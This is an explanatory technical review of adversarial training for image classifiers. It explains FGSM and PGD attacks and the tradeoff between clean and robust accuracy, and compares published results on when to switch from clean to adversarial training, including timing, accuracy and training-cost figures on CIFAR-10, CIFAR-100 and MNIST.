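# When to introduce adversarial training: effects on clean accuracy and robustness

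## Adversarial training and its starting point

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often a neural network that classifies images, to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered the input to cause a mistake. Ordinary or "clean" training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on unaltered images. Adversarial training first uses an attack to alter each image, within a fixed limit, so that the error is as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

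Training runs in epochs, each one a full pass through the training images. The attack can start in the first epoch, start after a period of clean training, or be phased in gradually. The choice affects accuracy on ordinary images, resistance to attack and the amount of computation, but for years few people treated it as a choice. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 21 training recipes for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Only two of the recipes list any warm-up for the attack.

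### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With weights (2, −1, 3, −2), the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), whose true class is +1, has a score of 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier is correct. An attacker who can change each value by at most 0.05 does the most damage by lowering every value that has a positive weight and raising every value that has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65) and its score becomes 0.9 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.3 = −0.1, so the classifier mislabels it as −1.

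The score fell by 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this fall grows with the number of input values, even when the limit on the change to each value stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If every weight has an absolute size of 0.01 and the limit is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case shift is 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by less than 0.02. In one of their experiments, a linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% under attack with a much larger limit of 0.25.

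### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct class, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the data come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The network $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single input value, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is its upper limit. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss, and in the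 outer minimisation, the trainer chooses $\theta$ to lower it.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, and training relies on gradients to approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step, $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which each input value would have to move to raise the loss, and the sign keeps only "up" or "down". On a linear classifier this is exactly the worst case worked out above. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps instead:

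$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^k),y))\big)$$

The index $k$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips every value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The starting point $x^0$ is usually a random point inside the limit. Common settings for CIFAR-10 are $\epsilon=8/255$, $\alpha=2/255$ and ten steps. Eight steps of this size are enough to cross the whole permitted range.

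PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. They acknowledged that there might be isolated worse points that gradient methods rarely reach.

The trainer updates $\theta$ after each attack and generates the next batch of adversarial examples against the new weights, so the examples change throughout training. In the first epoch, they exploit the weaknesses of a nearly random network. Whether training on these early examples helps the finished network is still an open question.

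### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why they conflict

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack, and is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images. At a budget of 8/255, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has become the usual final test, is stronger than a short PGD run. The baseline network of Pang and colleagues had 53.6% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack.

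Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A network of the design that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with clean training, about eight points more than with adversarial training. Newer methods have improved this trade-off but not eliminated it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, reached 92.1% clean accuracy after training on a range of perturbation budgets. Its robust accuracy was 66.7% at 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255.

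Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, using an artificial classification task. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability $p$, say 95%. It also has $d$ weak features, noisy values with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\mu$ times the label. If $\mu=3/\sqrt{d}$, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\mu$ can push every weak feature's mean to the wrong side, after which the same classifier is right less than 1% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, this is a change of only 0.06 per feature, far too little to flip the strong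 feature.

Under their theorem, any classifier on this task with clean accuracy of at least $1-\kappa$ has robust accuracy of at most $\kappa p/(1-p)$, which is $19\kappa$ for $p=0.95$. Clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data does not help, because the tradeoff comes from the data distribution.

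Real photographs may not be like this, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed a task on which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still gives predictive but fragile features as one of the main explanations. Another explanation concerns the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs of different classes. A robust network must keep the whole box of permitted changes around each image on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every input, although clean training of the same networks worked.

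Some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training may be recoverable. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identified the training images that an attack can get misclassified with only a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the attack on those images hardly changed a ResNet-18's robustness and, at a suitable setting, raised its clean accuracy. This suggests that some of the loss comes from how adversarial training treats images near the decision boundary rather than from the data.

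In the artificial task, clean training rewards reliance on the weak features. This implies that adversarial training introduced later needs enough time, and enough freedom to change the weights, to undo that reliance.

### One notation for all schedules

It helps to write every schedule as a single objective that changes with the epoch $t$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-w(t))\,L(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;w(t)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon(t)}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

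The weight $w(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the adversarial loss, and $\epsilon(t)$ is the budget in force at that epoch.

| Schedule | $w(t)$ | $\epsilon(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from the start | 1 throughout | $\epsilon$ throughout |
| Hard switch at start epoch $S$ | 0 before $S$, 1 from $S$ on | $\epsilon$ from $S$ on |
| Ramp over $R$ epochs | 1 throughout | rises as $\epsilon\,t/R$, then stays at $\epsilon$ |
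| Constant mix | e.g. 0.5 throughout | $\epsilon$ throughout |

A hard switch with $S=0$ is adversarial training from the start, and a ramp becomes the same thing as $R$ approaches zero. Goodfellow and colleagues used the constant mix with $w=0.5$ and did not tune $w$. The recipes that Pang and colleagues collected include a ramp that raises the budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs.

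Some methods fit the form only loosely. TRADES, a widely used one, keeps the clean loss at full weight and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. *SORA* (2026) writes it as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and $1/\lambda$ (usually 6 on CIFAR-10) sets the strength of the penalty. A schedule could vary $1/\lambda$ over time just as it varies $w(t)$, with zero giving clean training.

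A larger share of clean examples also does not trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy at a fixed rate. When *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* doubled the sampling weight of clean examples, the ResNet-18 gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. A larger network gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.6 points at 8/255. Differences this small could be partly noise.

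### The learning rate that remains

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent changes the weights at each step $k$ by $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta_k g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Nearly all recipes lower the learning rate as training proceeds. A step schedule holds it constant and cuts it sharply at fixed epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, started at 0.1 and divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150 out of 200. A cosine schedule, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2016) described in *SGDR*, lowers it smoothly:

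$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\big(1+\cos(\pi t/N)\big)$$

with $N$ the total number of epochs.

If no gradient after the start epoch is longer than $G$, the remaining updates can move the weights by at most $G$ times the sum of the remaining learning rates. The fraction of the total learning-rate sum that remains at the start epoch is easy to compute for the step schedule above and for a cosine schedule from 0.1 to 0 over the same 200 epochs.

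| Start epoch | Step schedule | Cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 52% |
| 100 | 5% | 18% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

These are upper limits rather than forecasts. Gradients can become much larger when the attack first appears, which offsets some of the lost movement. But starting at epoch 100 on the step schedule leaves half the epochs and only a twentieth of the possible movement, so the number of epochs left is a poor measure of how late a start is. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) proposed a hard switch, called delayed adversarial training, and warned that the network cannot adapt if the switch comes after the learning rate has dropped.

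The same start epoch can also fall at different points in the learning-rate schedule, depending on the recipe. Pang and colleagues list one recipe that first cuts the learning rate at epoch 60 of 120 and another that waits until epoch 100 of 110. Some schedules raise the rate as well. Loshchilov and Hutter periodically raised it again while keeping the current weights, a "warm restart", and a trainer could do the same when adversarial training begins.

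### Three failures and their curves

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on test images, even against the attack used in training. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the fall began shortly after the first learning-rate cut, and robust test error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, so monitoring only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

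Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of single-step adversarial training in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. The network has adapted to the weak attack used in training and has no defence against a stronger one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the problem in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, where one of their FGSM-trained networks ended with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% against PGD. Running PGD on a small batch of training images from time to time can detect the collapse, but comparing training and test accuracy cannot, because both fail together.

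In robust underfitting, robust accuracy is low on both training and test images, the two curves are close together, and often both are still rising when training stops. This happens when the period of effective adversarial training is too short. A network that is too small can also produce low curves, but more epochs will not raise them. A curve that has flattened at a low level is harder to interpret, because the learning rate may have become too small for further improvement.

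Rice and colleagues ran single-step adversarial training with a learning rate that rises and then falls back to zero. They found that training for too few epochs kept the network from reaching its best robustness, while training for too many caused robust overfitting. After 50 epochs, the final network was about as robust as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run.

### What an attack costs

For each batch, clean training needs one forward pass through the network to compute the output and loss, and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A $T$-step attack adds $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes before each weight update, so an epoch of ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as many passes as a clean epoch. Measured training time increases by a smaller factor. Gupta and colleagues trained two networks for 155 epochs on the same hardware. The smaller network took 1.1 hours with clean training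 and 6.8 hours with ten-step PGD, and the larger took 2.2 hours and 14.7 hours.

This was the first practical reason to delay the attack. Based on the larger network's timings, training on clean examples for the first 50 epochs would save about four of the 14.7 hours. Gradually increasing the budget $\epsilon$ saves time only if the number of attack steps increases with it, because with the same number of steps, an attack with a small $\epsilon$ needs as many passes as one with a large $\epsilon$.

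The compute saved by delaying adversarial training matters less when the attack is faster. An epoch of FGSM training takes about as much compute as two clean epochs. Wong and colleagues used FGSM, with randomly initialized perturbations and other speed-ups, to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. When training is this fast, the main reason to delay adversarial training would be to make the finished network more accurate.

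## Switching from clean to adversarial training: methods and measured effects

The simplest way to delay adversarial training is to start with clean training and switch all at once at a chosen epoch. A later switch saves more computation, but past some point it makes the finished network worse.

In an early test of switching from clean to adversarial training, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*) trained an image classifier for about 150,000 weight updates on 50 machines. They used only clean images for the first 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 updates, then batches that mixed clean and adversarial images. Clean accuracy differed by at most 0.2% across these delays once training had run long enough, but the longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%.

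The longest delay, about 27% of training, had no clear benefit. This may be partly because the batches mixed clean and adversarial images. A network that keeps training on clean images probably loses less clean accuracy to adversarial training, so there is less accuracy for a delay to recover.

### Attacks made from earlier weights

Gupta and colleagues made a stronger case for delay, arguing that the adversarial examples from the first part of training are nearly useless to the finished network. To test this, they trained a WideResNet-28x10, an image network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD from the first epoch. They then used each set of weights from earlier epochs to compute perturbations for the test images, and measured how often the finished network classified the perturbed images correctly.

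The finished network had 86.8% clean accuracy and 48.5% robust accuracy against attacks on its own weights. It scored close to its clean accuracy on adversarial examples generated in the early epochs of training, so they had little effect on it. The examples became much stronger against it at the first learning-rate cut, after epoch 100, because the weights changed little from then on. A smaller network, ResNet-50, showed the same pattern.

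Gupta and colleagues concluded that early adversarial examples do little for robustness and may lower the final accuracy. Their test supports only the narrower claim that these examples are weak against the finished network. At epoch 10 the examples were strong against the network, and the updates they caused affected all the later weights, so they could have been useful then despite being weak against the finished network.

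Adversarial examples also tend to be weaker against networks other than the one they were computed on. Gupta and colleagues measured this too, by attacking a network that had delayed adversarial training with examples from separately trained copies. The network's accuracy was 49.7% under direct attack, 65.7% on examples from another delayed copy, and 69.4% on examples from a copy with adversarial training throughout. Examples from a clean-trained copy left it at 86.7%, about one point below its clean accuracy. Since even examples from a fully trained robust network are much weaker against a different set of weights, some of the weakness of the early examples would be expected anyway. Training runs that use clean images in place of the early adversarial ones provide better evidence.

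### A fixed switch and an automatic one

Delayed adversarial training adds one setting, the epoch $S$ at which adversarial training starts. The learning-rate schedule continues unchanged through the switch, with one exception. For a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues restarted the optimizer and its learning rate at the switch.

The 155-epoch training runs switched to adversarial training at several different epochs, including 45, 65 and 85 for two ResNets on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy stayed near zero until the switch, then rose much faster than in adversarial training from random weights. On the WideResNet, switching before the first learning-rate cut gave better results than adversarial training from the start, while switching after the cut lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The proposed rule of thumb is to switch after clean test accuracy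 has flattened but before the first learning-rate cut.

They also proposed a way to choose $S$ automatically. At the end of each clean epoch $i$, the trainer compares the training loss $L_i$ with its average over the previous $W$ epochs, and switches when the two are within $D$ per cent of each other:

$$\bar L_i=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}L_{i-j},\qquad |L_i-\bar L_i|\le\frac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i$$

Suppose $W=5$ and $D=5$, and the last five losses are 0.50, 0.44, 0.40, 0.37 and 0.35, with an average of 0.412. A new loss of 0.33 is 20% below that average, so clean training continues. Some epochs later, the last five losses might be 0.212, 0.209, 0.206, 0.203 and 0.200, with an average of 0.206. A new loss of 0.198 is 4% below that average, so adversarial training begins with the next epoch.

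When the loss falls by a small fraction $r$ in each epoch, it is below its running average by a fraction of about $r(W+1)/2$. With $W=5$ and $D=5$, the switch therefore happens when the loss is falling by less than about 1.7% per epoch. The switch happens later with a larger $W$ and earlier with a larger $D$.

The rule adds almost no computation, because training computes the loss anyway. But Gupta and colleagues tuned $W$ and $D$ by experiment, so the rule replaces one setting, the start epoch, with two. It is useful only if the same values of $W$ and $D$ work across networks and datasets that have different best start epochs.

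The algorithm initially sets $S$ to the total number of epochs and changes it only when the loss meets the condition. If the loss keeps falling quickly, the network gets no adversarial training. The rule also ignores the learning rate, so it can switch after a learning-rate cut, which gave worse results in the paper's own experiments. Setting a latest start epoch before the first cut would prevent both problems.

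### Results on three datasets

In the table below, the number before each arrow is for adversarial training from the start, and the number after it is for delayed adversarial training. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Gupta and colleagues measured robust accuracy with the same attacks they used in training, which were ten-step PGD at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and forty-step PGD at 0.3 for MNIST.

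| Dataset and network | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 48.5 → 49.7 | 86.8 → 87.9 | 14.7 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 41.0 → 41.1 | 75.2 → 74.4 | 6.8 → 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 37.0 → 40.4 | 73.8 → 72.8 | 2.5 → 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 15.2 → 15.2 | 44.2 → 46.6 | 6.9 → 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.2 → 14.2 | 44.7 → 46.7 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
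| MNIST, two-layer network | 91.4 → 91.9 | 98.2 → 98.2 | 2.2 → 1.9 |

The point at which the WideResNet switched can be roughly estimated from the training times. A full clean run takes 2.2 hours and a full adversarial run 14.7, both over 155 epochs, so a clean epoch is about 0.081 hours shorter than an adversarial one. The delayed run saved 6.9 hours, equivalent to about 85 clean epochs, or 55% of training. The same calculation for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 gives 84 clean epochs.

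Delaying adversarial training did not lower robust accuracy on any of the six networks, but raised it noticeably only for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Most of that gain disappears when both runs stop soon after the first learning-rate cut. Clean accuracy rose by 2.4 and 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.1 on the WideResNet, but fell by 0.8 and 1.0 points on the two smaller CIFAR-10 networks. These results are much stronger evidence that delay saves time without lowering robustness than that it generally improves accuracy.

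Results were similar under stronger attacks. Under 100-step PGD, the WideResNet scored 46.5% with adversarial training from the start and 47.4% when it was delayed. The delayed network scored 2.0 points higher at a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 and 0.2 points lower at 12/255.

Delaying adversarial training made the largest difference on MNIST, at perturbation budgets above the 0.3 used in training. At 0.3, the two networks performed almost the same, but at 0.36, robust accuracy was 13.4% without the delay and 62.2% with it. The 0.36 figures come from forty-step PGD, and a more varied set of attacks could narrow the gap.

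Gupta and colleagues checked whether the result depended on training length. They roughly halved the number of epochs for the WideResNet, moving the learning-rate cuts and the switch earlier to match. On this shorter schedule, the delay cut training time from 9.5 to 6.8 hours, a saving of 28% rather than 47%, and robust accuracy was almost two points higher than without the delay. They also repeated the original WideResNet experiment with different random starting weights and got similar curves, but did not report a standard deviation.

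### The price of a later switch

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that a network's neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how it learns, hardly changed between epochs 10 and 100 under any of the training methods they compared. This suggested that clean training could replace adversarial training during those epochs, so they tested later start epochs for adversarial training and measured the results with AutoAttack.

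They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the 200-epoch step schedule of Rice and colleagues, which cuts the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. They applied the delay to ordinary PGD training and to TE, a variant that avoids robust overfitting. On one graphics card, a clean epoch took 25 seconds and an adversarial epoch 90 seconds. With a switch at epoch $S$, the total in seconds is

$$25S+90(200-S)=18{,}000-65S$$

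A switch at epoch 100 therefore reduces training from 18,000 seconds to 11,500, and a switch at epoch 140 reduces it to 8,900, just under half the original time. In general, if a share $s$ of epochs is clean, and a clean epoch takes $c$ seconds and an adversarial one $a$, switching saves a fraction $s(1-c/a)$ of the training time. The ratio $c/a$ was 0.28 for Li and colleagues and 0.15 for the WideResNet of Gupta and colleagues, so the same share of clean epochs saves a smaller fraction of the time for Li and colleagues.

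Their detailed accuracy figures are for TE:

| Start epoch | Seconds | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| 90 | 12,150 | 81.2 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| 110 | 10,850 | 81.7 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| 150 | 8,250 | 77.3 | 49.4 | 43.6 |
| 160 | 7,600 | 78.3 | 49.6 | 43.2 |

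Every delay in switching to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the drop was 1.1 to 1.5 points for switches up to epoch 110, 3.3 points at epoch 140, and 6.9 points at epoch 150. Clean accuracy barely changed for switches up to epoch 140, then fell by about four points when the switch was delayed to epoch 150.

Li and colleagues recommend switching between epochs 110 and 140, after the first learning-rate cut and before the second, and describe the loss of accuracy as small and acceptable. Their results support switching early in this range. Compared with no delay, switching at epoch 110 saves 7,150 seconds and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points. Moving the switch from epoch 110 to 140 saves another 1,950 seconds but lowers accuracy by a further 1.9 points. Saving that extra half hour or so would rarely justify the additional loss of accuracy, unless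 the trainer has to repeat the run many times.

Their advice also seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who warned against any switch after the first learning-rate cut. But Gupta and colleagues cut the WideResNet's learning rate at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105, so a switch soon after the first cut left at most five epochs before the second. Measured by the sum of the remaining learning rates, a switch at epoch 105 in their schedule is about as late as a switch at epoch 150 in Li and colleagues' schedule, where accuracy also fell sharply.

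The two groups' results still differ for earlier switches. The WideResNet gained about one point of robust accuracy from a switch at 55% of training, while the ResNet-18 with TE lost more than one point from a switch at 45%. One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues had a baseline that was easier to beat. Their baseline, ordinary PGD training, suffers from robust overfitting that a delay could prevent, whereas TE already avoids it.

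### A sweep from no clean epochs to 60%

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained networks for 100 epochs and varied the initial clean phase from 0 to 60 epochs across runs, in steps of ten. Their method, which they call Adversarial Evolution Training, is the same hard switch. They used 20-step PGD at 8/255 and a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to zero over the whole run.

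| Clean epochs out of 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 40.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 35.1 |
| Training time (seconds) | 12,385 | 11,339 | 10,293 | 9,247 | 8,201 | 7,155 | 6,109 |

The last row follows from their timings for a ResNet-50, 19.25 seconds for a clean epoch and 123.85 for an adversarial one.

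Up to 30 clean epochs, clean and robust accuracy hardly change while training time falls by a quarter. With 40 clean epochs, both are about a percentage point lower than with 30, and with 50 they fall several points further. Clean accuracy falls despite the extra clean training because the network loses some of what it learned from clean images when adversarial training begins, and has too little effective training left to recover.

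Wang and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 clean epochs, and used 20 in their other experiments. In three more comparisons with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy also rose, from 70.2% to 73.0%, 69.6% to 71.3% and 71.0% to 72.4%. AutoAttack accuracy changed by −0.02, +0.45 and +0.87 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.4. On MNIST, clean accuracy was the same and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

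The paper also adds the clean phase to other forms of adversarial training. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.9% and AutoAttack accuracy from 19.6% to 21.9%. This is the paper's largest gain in clean accuracy, but the TRADES baseline was poor. Ordinary PGD training reached 36.2% under AutoAttack in the same set of experiments, and TRADES usually does at least as well. The clean phase may have partly made up for settings that did not suit TRADES.

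The other baselines were also low. A CIFAR-10 network trained with good settings reaches nearly 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, as Pang and colleagues' baseline did. Wang and colleagues used standard library versions of the ResNets and changed only the final layer. Those versions suit much larger photographs and shrink a CIFAR-10 image heavily in their first layers, which probably explains much of the gap. The shape of the sweep may well carry over to better networks, though accuracy may start to fall at a different point.

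### Rapid gains after the switch

Robust accuracy rises very quickly once adversarial training begins. In the runs with 20 clean epochs, Wang and colleagues saw most of the increase between epochs 20 and 25, and sometimes within a single epoch. In their explanation of this "Magic Phase", the network already has features that separate the classes and only needs to make them robust, whereas a network with random weights has to learn both at once. A small pretrained vision transformer, a different type of image network, took about ten epochs to make the same transition.

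This speed is useful when training time is limited. Based on their timings, a run with 20 clean epochs finishes epoch 25 in about 1,000 seconds, compared with about 3,100 for a run that uses adversarial training throughout. Networks that start adversarial training from random weights gain robustness more slowly but, in most of these experiments, end up about equally robust.

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) offers some separate evidence that the starting weights matter. Its method starts adversarial training from the weights of a clean-trained network and also uses that network's outputs to guide training. Removing the clean-trained starting weights while keeping the rest of the method lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

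### Long-tailed data

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but many real datasets are long-tailed, with many images in a few classes and very few in the others. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with *Ignition Phase*, tested a clean phase on such data. It trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest.

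Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here, because a network can score well by doing well on the common classes. Wang and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the separate classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct images in class }c}{\text{all images in class }c}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Suppose a test set has 900 images of cats and 100 of trucks, and a network is right on 90% of the cats and 20% of the trucks. Its ordinary accuracy is 83%, but its balanced accuracy is 55%. Balanced robustness is the same average under attack.

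The network trained for 100 epochs, the first 40 on clean images with the usual classification loss. For the remaining 60, it trained on ten-step PGD examples with a loss that gives more weight to classes it classifies poorly. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 75, so 35 of the adversarial epochs ran at the full rate.

The 40 clean epochs raised balanced clean accuracy by 7.19 points and balanced robustness under AutoAttack by 1.04 points, compared with the same method without a clean phase. The gain in clean accuracy is far larger than any that Gupta and colleagues or *Ignition Phase* found for ordinary PGD training on balanced data. This may be because a class with few images is hard to learn under attack from the start, and the clean phase lets the network learn it first. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The clean phase also replaced 40 epochs of their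 special loss, so some of the gain may come from using that loss for a shorter time.

The researchers also tried a large vision transformer without pretraining. Their method reached 22.7% clean balanced accuracy, while an earlier method for long-tailed data stayed at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They credit the clean phase with stabilizing training. But the two methods also used different losses, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the clean phase.

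The paper's estimate of a 39.2% reduction in training time is slightly too high. The paper also reports that a clean epoch takes 0.139 times as long as an adversarial one, so using 40 clean epochs out of 100 saves 0.4 × (1 − 0.139), or 34.4%.

### Recommended start epochs as shares of training

The recommended start epochs differ widely, even when expressed as shares of total epochs. The start epoch for Gupta and colleagues is inferred from their training times.

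| Source | Total epochs | Start epoch | Share of training | Learning rate at the switch, relative to its initial value | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 155 | about 85 | 55% | 100% | 47% |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | 110–140 | 55–70% | 10% | 40–51% |
| *Ignition Phase* | 100 | 10–30 | 10–30% | 98–79% | 8–25% |
| *TAET* | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% | 34% |

The disagreement is partly about how much loss of robust accuracy is acceptable. Li and colleagues accepted losing up to 3.3 points to halve training time. By that standard, 50 clean epochs would be acceptable in the *Ignition Phase* sweep, since robust accuracy there is also 3.3 points lower. If Li and colleagues had allowed no loss, none of the start epochs in their table would have qualified.

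*Ignition Phase* suggests that long-tailed data need a longer clean phase, which would explain why 40 epochs worked better in *TAET*. The two experiments also differ in optimizer, learning-rate schedule and loss, so the data may not be the reason. Isolating the effect of the data would require varying the length of the clean phase on balanced and long-tailed versions of the same dataset, with everything else fixed.

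Adversarial training can start even later when the network is already robust. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) trained an object detector, a network that finds and labels every object in a picture, for 50 epochs, using a single-step attack in the adversarial phase. Robustness improved as they moved the start from epoch 2 towards epoch 35 and declined for later starts. They chose epoch 30, or 60% of training, because starting later added little robustness. But the main part of the detector came from an adversarially trained classifier, and an extra loss kept its features close to the original ones, which helped preserve that robustness during the clean phase. A start at 60% is therefore not a safe guide for a network with random initial weights.

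### Gains compared with run-to-run variation

Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks because the starting weights and image order are random. Most of these comparisons appear to use one run per setting, but Li and colleagues used more than one. The standard deviations for their delayed runs were 0.06 to 0.45 points for clean accuracy and 0.08 to 0.57 points for AutoAttack accuracy. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than one point about 8% of the time.

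Results for the same training method can vary by more than two points within a single paper. *Ignition Phase* reports clean accuracies from 67.5% to 71.0% for ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 across four tables, though some of that range could come from different networks. *TAET* reports AutoAttack accuracies of 39.2% and 37.1% in two tables for what appears to be the same setting, measured as ordinary rather than balanced accuracy. That 2.1-point gap is about twice the 1.04-point gain in balanced robustness from the clean phase.

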